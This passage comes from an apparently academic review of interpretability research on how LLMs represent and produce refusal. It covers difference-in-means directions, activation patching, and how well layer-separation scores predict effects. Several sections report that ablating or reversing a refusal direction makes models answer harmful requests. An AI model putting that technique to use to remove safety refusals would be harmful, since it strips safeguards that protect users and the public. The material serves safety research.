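A harmful set can contain requests that a model refuses for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a human. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b-it, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular.

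If these directions also have different layer profiles, the profile for a mixed set of prompts depends on the proportion of each category. Two teams could then name different layers for the same model because one team's prompts included more hate speech. Joad and colleagues measured the directions at one layer, so their results don't show whether the profiles differ. Plotting a separate profile for each category would show this.

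Topic doesn't seem to explain the differences between the eleven directions. Joad and colleagues had a language model label every prompt by topic, which produced 18 topics. Each kind of refusal covered many of them, and politics and law appeared in all eleven. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. In one case, they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and rebuilt the direction from those. With the new direction, the number of refusals that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six rewrites shifted the stated reason for refusal as intended, but the other two did not.

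The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as their baseline. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart, with nothing special in common between the refused ones. The three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the harmless average are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of about 0.5 could therefore come entirely from the shared baseline. Son and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls, which makes their 0.70 to 0.79 stronger evidence of a common component.

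Adding a direction to the activations doesn't distinguish the eleven kinds very well either. At the strength Joad and colleagues used for Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 percent of those it should answer. The main difference between directions was the reason the model gave for refusing.

### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

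Even contrast sets matched on everything above would confound harmfulness with refusal, because models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by also collecting harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They formed one cluster from the refused harmful prompts and another from the answered harmless prompts, then checked which cluster each kind of exception was closer to.

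Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request grouped by harmfulness, so harmless prompts were closer to other harmless prompts even if the model refused them. At the last token of the template, activations grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers chose these positions after noticing that models refuse much less often when the closing template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal may form at those tokens.

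They acknowledge another explanation for the result at the template token. The model may answer some harmful prompts because it misclassifies them as harmless. The activations would then still reflect harmfulness, but as the model classifies it. To test this, they appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Adding the harmfulness direction, taken at the last token of the request, changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, taken at the template's last token, generally left it at "No".

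This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. The evidence is less clear about what the refusal direction represents, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word. Zhao and colleagues explained, in reply to a reader's question, that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No". They suggest that the direction mostly triggers words associated with refusal. When the model is free to answer in other ways, adding the direction sometimes makes it decline and sometimes still produces something like "No".

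The angle between the directions is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but they took the directions at different tokens, and a model may represent the same thing differently at different positions. Reblitz-Richardson argues similarly that because moral content and refusal are readable at different positions, we should expect their directions to be nearly perpendicular given the architecture.

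*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this cosine changes with depth, using 300 prompts from AdvBench and 300 from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell in the late layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with a modest peak at layers 13 to 19 and a sharper rise at the last layer.

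The Llama peak might mean that the model links harmfulness to refusal in the middle layers, or it might come from differences in topic or style between AdvBench and UltraChat. Both directions are computed from these two datasets, so any such difference is in both directions and could raise their cosine similarity. The profile would look much the same if attention copied topic information to the template token by layer 12 and later layers overwrote it. Repeating the measurement with topic-matched prompts would distinguish these explanations.

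Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. Between layers 12 and 27, the cosine between the two directions fell from 0.45 to 0.27 in Llama but rose from 0.42 to 0.69 in Qwen. So the layers where the two are easiest to distinguish differ between models, and they may also differ between the prompt and the reply within a model.

### What "the refusal layer" can mean

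The signals in these studies stand out at very different depths:

| Signal | Model | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the prompt is readable (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Layer 1 of 64 |
| Knowledge and safety refusals shift activations most similarly (Son and colleagues) | Six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | 25–50% |
| Harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike (Chua and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Around layer 12 of 32 (38%) |
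| AUROC for refusal first exceeds 0.95 (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Layer 31 of 64 (48%) |
| AUROC for refusal reaches 0.996–0.998 (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Layers 50–55 of 64 (78–86%) |
| Part specific to knowledge refusals stands out (Son and colleagues) | Three further-trained models | Final layers |

The rows come from different models and measurements, so they don't form a single sequence. But even within Qwen3.5-VL-27B, a researcher could locate safety behavior at layer 1, 31 or 52 by choosing a different contrast or threshold. The layer where harmfulness and refusal are most alike is where they are hardest to tell apart, but it isn't necessarily the layer that determines whether the model refuses.

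The choice of layer can also depend on the intervention. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Joad and colleagues selected layer 16 for adding a refusal direction, but for removal they used a direction taken from layer 12 and a different token.

"The refusal layer" therefore has no definite meaning unless researchers specify the signal, the contrast and the token position. A claim such as "at the last token, refused and answered versions of the same request first become separable after layer 31" is narrower, but another researcher could test it.

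### Crossing harmfulness with the model's reply

The four groups that Zhao and colleagues used form a two-by-two design. Let HR be the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses, HA for harmful prompts it answers, BR for benign prompts it refuses and BA for benign prompts it answers. At a given layer and token,

harm effect = ½ [(HR − BR) + (HA − BA)]

refusal effect = ½ [(HR − HA) + (BR − BA)]

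The harm effect compares harmful with benign prompts while holding the reply constant, and the refusal effect does the reverse. They add up to HR − BA, which is approximately what ordinary contrast sets measure. The usual layer profile is therefore a sum of two profiles, and it can hide a complete change in what the activations represent. Here are some made-up average readings along one direction:

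| Layer | HR | HA | BR | BA | Usual contrast | Harm effect | Refusal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The usual contrast is 6 at both layer 10 and layer 20, although layer 10 mostly reflects harmfulness and layer 20 mostly reflects the coming reply. Joad and colleagues built all four groups, with 50 prompts in each, to test their interventions, but computed their directions using only HR and BA.

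The design separates harmfulness from refusal only if the groups are otherwise comparable, and researchers can't decide which prompts the model refuses. Benign prompts that a model refuses tend to contain alarming words, and harmful prompts that it answers may be milder or more innocently phrased. The measured effect of refusal would then include differences in vocabulary and severity. It would help to balance trigger words across all four groups and to include several versions of the same request, some refused and some answered.

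Researchers also have to sort prompts separately for each model. Joad and colleagues sorted some of their test prompts by Gemma's replies and reused them for Llama and Qwen. They warn that the results for those two models are not a true before-and-after comparison.

Sorting errors matter most in the small groups. On XSTest replies, Joad and colleagues found that searching for stock refusal phrases matched human labels 90 percent of the time, while a trained classifier matched them 96.3 percent of the time. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, and the phrase search mislabels a tenth of refusals and a tenth of answers, the "harmful but answered" group would contain about ten refusals and only four or five real answers. With its errors spread in the same way, the classifier would still produce a group that was about 40 percent refusals. Researchers should read the replies in the two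 small groups before plotting separate profiles for harm and refusal.

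## How ablation and patching measure a layer's effect

Even with perfectly matched prompts, comparing activations can show only that they differ. To find out whether a difference affects refusal, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the reply changes. They usually remove a direction from the activations, add one, or copy in activations from a run on another prompt.

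### Removing and adding a direction

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If r̂ is a difference-in-means direction r rescaled to length 1, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The dot product of x and r̂ gives how far x extends along r̂. Ablation removes that component and leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. For r = (3, 4), r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 5) extends 7 units along r̂, so ablation subtracts 7r̂ and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r̂ is zero.

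Activation addition pushes the activation along the direction instead:

x′ = x + αr

Here α sets the strength. With α = 1, (5, 5) becomes (8, 9). At the layer and token where r comes from, setting α = 1 moves the harmless average exactly onto the harmful one.

Arditi and colleagues made these the standard tests for refusal. They studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and chose each model's direction by its effect on behavior, not by a similarity score. For each candidate direction, they measured how strongly the model favored refusal on harmful validation prompts after ablating the direction and on harmless ones after adding it. They discarded candidates that failed to induce refusal or that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Of the rest, they kept the one whose ablation suppressed refusal most.

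They also excluded the last fifth of the layers. A direction found there might represent only the words that open a refusal, such as "I", so removing it would block those words without changing the decision to refuse.

After ablation, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. After addition, they refused most harmless requests. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. Llama 2 models gave far fewer harmful replies after ablation if their default system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) was present.

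The chosen direction came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The experiments don't establish that these are the refusal layers. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token position, which tests the direction rather than any one layer. They added the direction only at the layer it came from, so that test is more local. It shows that later layers will turn this signal into a refusal if they receive it from that layer, but not that the layer normally produces the signal.

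Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and note that it might represent harm or danger. It also may not account for all of refusal, since Joad and colleagues found that several components of refusal remained after ablation.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient. The rest of the recipient's run then continues from the copied activation. (The two runs can also come from two versions of a model, such as one before and one after fine-tuning.)

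The usual outcome measure uses logits, the scores that a model computes for every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The researcher picks a token that typically opens a refusal and one that typically opens an answer:

logit difference = logit of refusal token − logit of compliance token

To make effects comparable across prompts, the researcher divides the change by the gap between the two original runs:

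normalized effect = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the recipient now behaves like the donor. Here is an invented example with the tokens "Sorry" and "Sure":

| Run | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 14 | 6 | +8 |
| Harmless prompt | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Harmless prompt, layer 10 copied from harmful run | 9 | 7 | +2 |
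| Harmful prompt, layer 10 copied from harmless run | 12 | 7 | +5 |

Copying the layer's activations from the harmful run into the harmless run has an effect of (2 + 4) / (8 + 4) = 0.5 and makes "Sorry" the likelier opening. Copying them from the harmless run into the harmful run has an effect of (5 − 8) / (−4 − 8) = 0.25, and "Sorry" remains the likelier opening.

The two directions answer different questions. Copying a harmful activation into a harmless run tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal. Copying a harmless activation into a harmful run tests whether the original was necessary for refusal. The answers can be opposite, as they are for a component A that works alongside a component B:

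| How the model works | Harmful A copied into harmless run | Harmless A copied into harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B triggers refusal | Model refuses | Model still refuses |
| Refusal needs both A and B | Model still answers | Model answers |

*Refusal mechanisms*, a report on early experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat, describes a case like the upper row. The researchers found six attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) whose outputs on harmful prompts could induce refusal on harmless ones. When they doubled the six outputs, the model explicitly refused to explain how to make a pie. But when they replaced or removed the same heads' outputs on harmful prompts, the model still refused strongly. The heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so the model must have other ways to produce it.

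A researcher who tested only for necessity would have dismissed those heads. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a necessity test that replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on a prompt the model answered. The most effective replacements each turned refusal into compliance on 3 of 49 over-refused prompts, and none did so on any of the 10 harmful prompts. The paper infers that refusal is distributed over many layers, which is plausible, but a few redundant heads would give the same result. With only ten harmful prompts, zero successes is also compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

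### What a step in a patching profile means

Many patching experiments copy the whole residual stream at one token, one layer at a time. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the copied vector includes everything earlier layers wrote at that token. If patching the last token has an effect near 0 through layer 11 and near 1 from layer 12 on, then by layer 12 the residual stream there contains enough information to determine the reply. Layer 12 may have computed that information, or its attention module may have copied in something that layer 5 computed at an earlier token.

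Copying the last token's vector after the final layer must have an effect of 1 in any model, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Copying the residual stream at every token would be even less informative, because everything downstream would match the donor's run and the effect would be 1 at every layer.

*Refusal mechanisms* shows how much a layer's effect depends on which token is patched. The researchers used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object to make, such as a bomb or a pie. Copying activations from harmful runs into harmless ones had a strong effect at the object's token in early layers and at the last token in late layers. It also had an effect in layers 5 to 15 at a token inside the closing template marker, which has no obvious connection to harm. When they copied this token's activation at layer 9, the model refused but still described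 the request as being about pie. The copied activation was apparently closer to a judgment of harm than to a representation of the object.

A late peak at the last token is weak evidence that late layers compute refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* patched the residual stream of nine fine-tuned models, copying harmless activations into harmful runs, and the effect peaked in late layers in all nine. The paper describes these layers as executing the refusal, but the peak would appear whether or not they did. The way the effect rises is more informative. In two of the three Llama versions, it was lowest at layer 12 and then grew gradually, which is evidence against a single decisive layer.

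Patching only the output of one attention module or MLP comes closer to measuring a layer's own role, because it excludes what earlier layers added directly to the residual stream. It still can't show whether an attention module computed a signal or only moved it from another token.

Researchers can trace an effect through the model by patching one component while holding others at their original outputs. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) changed attention outputs in earlier layers, which shifted the final preference for refusal. Restoring the later MLPs' original outputs removed much more of this shift than restoring later attention outputs did. Part of the early attention modules' influence therefore passes through later MLPs.

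### Which components write the refusal signal

Siu and colleagues looked for the components that build up the refusal direction in four chat models. For each model, they used the direction whose removal at a single layer produced the most harmful replies. That layer was roughly halfway through the network in all four models. They then removed the direction from the outputs of individual attention modules and MLPs before that layer, rather than from the residual stream. They started with all of these components and repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least, until dropping another would have weakened the effect too much.

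| Model | Layer of the direction | Share of earlier components kept | Effect retained | Effect of the components left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 13 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 14 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 17 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient, meaning that removing the direction from these components is enough to suppress refusal. This shows that refusal normally depends on the components' output along that direction, but not that the components could cause a refusal by themselves. The paper acknowledges that the sets may not be the smallest possible. In Qwen3-4B, the excluded components still had about a third of the full effect, so refusal there is only partly confined to the set.

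The sets also span many layers. In Mistral, the set includes the attention modules of layers 8 and 11 and the MLPs of layers 9 to 16. The upper end of this apparent band of middle layers comes from the method, which considers only components before the layer where the direction was taken.

In all four models, attention modules made the largest single contributions to the direction, while MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out. The MLPs tended to write toward refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, whereas some attention modules did so mainly on harmful ones. Two of Qwen3-4B's MLPs wrote against the direction.

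Weng and colleagues seem to find the reverse. They compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each module, they measured how much its output raised the logits of refusal tokens relative to compliance tokens on harmful prompts, compared with harmless ones. MLPs contributed more than attention modules in every tuned model. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64 percent of the MLPs' positive contribution in the tuned models, compared with 23 percent in the base models.

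These findings are compatible because they concern different signals. Siu and colleagues measured contributions to a direction in the middle of the network, which later layers still have to turn into words. Weng and colleagues measured support for specific words, using the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into logits. An early layer could contribute a lot to refusal in a form that this method doesn't detect, so the method favors late layers. That bias can't explain the increase from base to tuned models, because Weng and colleagues measured both in the same way. Attention modules may bring evidence of harm to the last token by the middle of the network, and late MLPs may then turn it into an opening such as "I cannot".

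The training method also affects which components matter. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* fine-tuned three base models on closely matched data by having them imitate example replies, by having them imitate replies that first reason about safety, and by preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest component after plain imitation was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After training on reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal with an effect of +0.90. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated under all three methods, but unlike in Llama, the layer 31 MLP suppressed refusal after training on reasoning.

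These comparisons cover only the five layers with the largest whole-stream patching effects in each model. Whole-stream patching favors late layers, so the experiment could not have detected an important attention module at layer 10. The results are good evidence that training changes how late layers produce refusals, but not that the important components are all late.

### Backups and counterweights

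Removing a component can have little effect because other components compensate. In the best-studied example, the model GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the right name to the output, and if researchers remove them, backup heads do more of the copying.

The backups are hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one, which identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much that effect grew after the three primary heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

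Whole layers can also appear to compensate, which earlier researchers named the Hydra effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts a partial explanation that involves no backup component. Removing one contribution can enlarge the others because of normalization.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent repair comes from components that already opposed each other in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 6 to the correct answer's logit, and that output causes a later head to subtract 2. Removing the first head also removes the later head's subtraction, so the logit falls by 4 instead of 6. No component has started doing new work, even though a third of the damage appears to have been repaired.

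This distinction affects what a small ablation effect on refusal means. If a layer has a true backup, the layer does contribute to refusal, and removing both would reveal this. A counterweight, however, doesn't provide a second route to refusal. Testing layers one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

Siu and colleagues found similar redundancy at the start of their search. When they removed the refusal direction from all but one candidate component, it made almost no difference which one they spared, and no component could restore refusal by itself. The effects of individual components became visible only after the researchers had pruned the set. Taken alone, the initial results would have wrongly suggested that none of the components had a role.

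### Damage that looks like an effect

An intervention can also stop a model from refusing by damaging it more generally. Siu and colleagues tested for this by measuring accuracy on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. In Phi-4-Mini, removing the refusal direction from every component before the chosen layer lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on general knowledge and 28.1 on mathematics. Removing it from only the selected components, and only in about half of the coordinates, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on each test. In the other three models, even the broader removal lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the effect on refusal in those three models, or the effect of the smaller intervention in Phi-4-Mini.

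Adding a direction can do more harm. In the Llama model that *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained by plain imitation, adding a direction at strength 10 cut accuracy on a knowledge test from 35.5 percent to zero. Changing a single attention head in the same model made it repeat the word "I", which a search for refusal phrases might count as a refusal.

The same experiment shows the value of a run at strength zero, which should leave the model unchanged. In one example, the model just repeated the question at strength zero, although it gives a coherent refusal without the intervention. The intervention code had evidently disturbed the model even though it added nothing.

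Removing random components is another useful control. *From Detection to Refusal* removed attention heads that attend to harmful words and neurons that write toward refusal. It compared the effect on later refusal-related heads with the effect of removing the same number of random heads and neurons, averaged over 10 draws. If random removals suppress refusal just as much, the effect isn't specific to the chosen components.

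The strength of an added vector also needs to suit the layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* pushed a Gemma model toward refusal at two sets of five layers. In the first set, where the average activations for harmful and harmless inputs were far apart relative to the size of the activations, the push reduced the rate of successful attacks from 36.0 to 17.2 percent. In the second set, which had the largest patching effects, it reduced the rate only from 38.0 to 32.8 percent. The first set was mostly earlier, so the push could affect more of the layers that followed. Activations also grow with depth, so a vector of the same length is a larger disturbance in an earlier layer. Part of the difference may therefore come from the relative strength of the push rather than the layers' roles.

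### How the comparison prompt and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much patching results depend on choices researchers often treat as details. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL had to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the prompt, then copied MLP outputs from the original run into the corrupted run to see which layers restored the answer "Paris".

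They corrupted the prompt either by naming another landmark, the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely noticeable with the other landmark. Across their settings for this task, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a substituted landmark.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. When the task was to complete a sentence with a name, the heads that copy the answer put 58 percent of their attention on the right name without noise. With noise, they put 26 percent on the right name and 21 percent on the wrong one. Replacing one name with another preserved the heads' usual attention pattern, so Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible.

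For refusal, changing "bomb" to "pie" is a replacement of this kind. Patching between a harmful request and an unrelated everyday instruction avoids noise, but it copies differences in topic and sentence form as well as harmfulness. The resulting profile has the same ambiguity as a similarity profile from unmatched prompts, even though the experiment is causal.

Zhang and Nanda also examined patching several neighboring layers together. When they used noise as the corruption, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs produced peak effects 1.40 to 1.75 times the sums of the corresponding single-layer effects. The layers in a window may work together, or patching them all may stop corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, a large effect from patching a window does not show that any single layer in it has a large effect alone. The same caution applies to the scaling test for safety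 layers, which changes ranges of layers at once.

The choice of metric also affects which components patching detects. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so if corruption has reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, a component that works against the answer can lower it by at most 0.03. In the name task, Zhang and Nanda missed one such component when they used probabilities but detected it with the logit difference.

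Refusal has this problem at the other end of the scale, because a chat model may be almost certain to refuse a harmful prompt. A patch that lowers the probability of a refusal opening from 0.999 to 0.99 changes it by only 0.009, but lowers the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by 2.3, as much as a drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.09 would. Arditi and colleagues compared candidate directions using log-odds computed from the total probability of a few typical refusal openings.

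### Scoring the reply

First-token logits are quick to compute but only approximate whether a model refuses. *Refusal mechanisms* compares the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure", but in the paper's examples the model's refusals begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Counting "I" as a refusal token is also unreliable, because "I" can begin an offer to help. When the researchers patched the six heads without doubling their outputs, the reply began "I'm happy to help" and then declined to give a recipe with illegal ingredients.

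Scoring whole replies avoids this but requires choosing a judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* scored the same Gemma models on harmless XSTest prompts with a phrase search and with LlamaGuard-3, a model trained to detect harmful content. For the model trained by plain imitation, the phrase search counted 36.0 percent of replies as refusals and LlamaGuard-3 counted none. The scores differ because a refusal to answer a harmless question contains nothing harmful, so LlamaGuard-3 correctly labels it safe.

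Each score can mislead on harmful prompts. A reply with no stock phrase might refuse in unusual words, evade the request or be nonsense, and a reply judged safe might be a refusal or incoherent. If ablation makes stock phrases less common and harmful content more common, that is therefore much better evidence that it has removed refusal than either change alone.

Measuring small effects also requires repeated runs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* ran the same Gemma model twice with the same software and hardware, always choosing the most likely next token. The replies to 18 of 256 harmless prompts, or 7 percent, still changed from refusal to compliance. If other models vary as much, a change in 3 of 49 replies, or 6 percent, doesn't show that a head has an effect.

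## Whether similarity scores predict which layers matter

Researchers can measure each layer's effect on refusal by intervening on it. They can then check whether the layers where harmful and harmless prompts look most different are also the layers where an intervention changes the reply. This requires taking both measurements in the same model, preferably at layers with low scores as well as high ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to doing this.

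### Clear separation with little effect

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured both in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method sorts activations into regions without using the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Each activation joins the region of the nearest earlier example or, if none is close enough, starts a new region. Before sorting, Rumbelow subtracts a common center from every activation so that a shared offset can't distort the distances, as it does in raw cosine profiles.

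At each layer, Rumbelow sorted the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts into regions. The separation score is the share of harmful prompts in regions that contain no harmless ones. It peaked at 99 percent at layer 18 in Gemma and 100 percent at layer 17 in Llama, but reached only 23 percent in Gemma's base model and 53 percent in Llama's.

Rumbelow then intervened at four layers in each model. The intervention goes one step further than directional ablation, because it replaces the removed component with the average for harmless prompts. For a single direction r̂ and a harmless average b, it is

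x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + (b · r̂) r̂

In the earlier example, the activation (5, 5) extends 7 units along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6). If harmless activations extend 2 units along r̂ on average, replacing the 7 units with 2 gives (2, 1). Rumbelow did this for all the directions spanned by the averages of the harmful regions, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the replies to 32 harmful prompts contained the requested content. Neither model answered any of these prompts without the intervention.

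| Layer | Harmful requests answered, Gemma-2-2B-it | Layer | Harmful requests answered, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | 10 | 19% |
| 14 | 88% | 14 | 91% |
| 18 (clearest separation) | 22% | 17 (clearest separation) | 16% |
| 24 | 16% | 31 | 3% |

With 32 prompts, the difference between 28 answers and 7 is far too large to be noise. In Llama, however, the separation score reaches 98 percent by layer 12 and never falls below that afterward, so layers 14 and 17 differ by at most two points in separation but by 75 points in effect. From layer 12 on, the score is too close to its maximum to distinguish between layers, like an AUROC that has reached 1.0, so the problem is less that it favors the wrong layer than that it favors none.

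The effect at layers 17 and 18 may be weak because earlier layers have already used the harm signal, as layer 10 did in the invented model at the start. Or the intervention may have damaged the replies, since it covered more directions at these layers than at layer 14 (37 instead of 29 in Gemma, for example), and a garbled reply counts as not answering. The intervention clearly damaged replies at layer 31 of Llama, where 30 of the 32 were empty. Sorting the unsuccessful replies into refusals and broken text would show which explanation is right. Testing more layers would also help, since layer 14 is only the best of the four tested.

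The type of intervention mattered as much as the layer. When Rumbelow removed the harmful component at layer 14 without adding the harmless average, Llama answered 34 percent of the requests and Gemma answered none. A researcher who tried only removal would have concluded that layer 14 of Gemma has no effect on refusal. Removing random directions or directions spanned by harmless regions had no effect in either model.

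The separation score also fails to predict which prompts a model refuses. Of the 78 harmful prompts that Llama answered, 75 were in wholly harmful regions. For Gemma, 32 of 34 were. Rumbelow infers that these failures occur after the model has represented the harmfulness of the request. That is plausible, but the harmful prompts come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so a region could also be wholly harmful because its prompts share a style or topic. To check this, Rumbelow clustered the prompts by the words and word pairs they contain, which put only 27 percent of harmful prompts in wholly harmful clusters. So vocabulary alone doesn't explain the separation, though a model can represent style and topic in ways that word counts miss.

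This result is compatible with the earlier finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that activations at the template's last token group by whether the model refuses. They asked which of two large clusters an activation was closer to, while Rumbelow divided the same kind of activations into about 160 small regions. Harmful prompts that a model answers could have their own regions that lie nearer to the harmless prompts.

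### Separation as a first filter

A score might still help shortlist layers even if it can't identify the best one. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the separation between harmful and harmless prompts to shortlist layers before choosing one of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They computed the difference-in-means direction at each layer and measured how far each prompt's activation extends along it. They scored each layer by Cohen's d, the distance between the harmful and harmless averages divided by the typical spread within a group. They then tested the top candidates by intervening with each layer's direction on 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts.

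| Layer | Cohen's d | Harmful prompts still refused after suppressing the direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.49 | 56% | 81% |
| 6 | 2.45 | 44% | 88% |
| 8 | 2.45 | 6% | 0% |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0% | 88% |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0% | 94% |
| 5 | 2.35 | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 2.31 | 81% | 69% |
| 11 | 2.27 | 19% | 38% |

Layer 7 has the clearest separation, but the model still refused more than half of the harmful prompts after the intervention at that layer. Across the shortlisted layers, the rank correlation between separation and how much the intervention suppressed refusal is only about 0.06. Of the layers that did well on both tests, Habibi and colleagues chose layer 10, which disrupted the model's other predictions the least. It induced refusal on just one more prompt than layer 9.

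The low correlation doesn't show that the filter is useless, because all eight layers have similar scores, between 2.27 and 2.49, and the filter is meant to exclude layers with much lower scores. To test whether it excludes the right layers, researchers would have to intervene at some of the excluded ones too. If many of those interventions also suppressed refusal completely, the filter would have saved computing time without singling out the layers that matter for refusal.

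The intervention was also stronger than ordinary ablation. Habibi and colleagues subtracted 2.1 times the component along the direction, which reversed the component and made it 10 percent larger. The third column therefore shows the effect of reversing the signal and doesn't establish that refusal needs it.

The most effective layer tested came three or four layers before the layer with the clearest separation in Rumbelow's two models, but two or three layers after it in this model. A researcher therefore can't find the most effective layer by starting at the one with the clearest separation and moving a fixed number of layers in one direction.

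### Where the harm signal rises fastest

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the layer where a difference grows fastest should be a better guess at which layer matters than the layer where the difference is largest. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, provide some evidence for this. At each layer, they find a harm direction by linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the difference in means between groups and adjusts it for variation within each group. They compute the cosine between this direction and a prompt's last-token activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine for harmful prompts is near zero up to about layer 8, rises through the middle layers, and is highest in the late layers.

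Researchers took 200 jailbreak prompts and removed the harm direction at one layer at a time. The rise was usually fastest at a layer between 14 and 18.

| Where they removed the harm direction | Refusal rate, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate, OLMo2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer of fastest rise | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

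The comparison with layer 30 is more informative than the one with layer 4. The harm signal is strong at layer 30, yet removing it has little effect. At layer 4, harmful prompts have almost no component along the harm direction, so the intervention had almost nothing to remove.

Their classifier for harmful prompts shows the same contrast between reading a signal and intervening on it. In Llama, its F1 score (which penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms) was 84.9 when it used only layers 22 and later, and 84.2 when it used layers 11 to 21. By this measure, the late layers are about as useful as the middle ones for detecting harmful prompts, although removing the signal at layer 30 has far less effect than removing it in the middle layers.

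Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that the signal determines the model's safety behavior at the layer of fastest rise, but they tested only three depths, which can't establish this because any middle layer might have worked as well. Testing layers 10, 12 and 20 would show whether the fastest rise identifies anything more specific than the middle of the network. The model still refused 61 percent of the prompts, so most refusals didn't depend on this signal at this layer. The judge was LlamaGuard-3, which may not reliably distinguish a refusal from another harmless reply.

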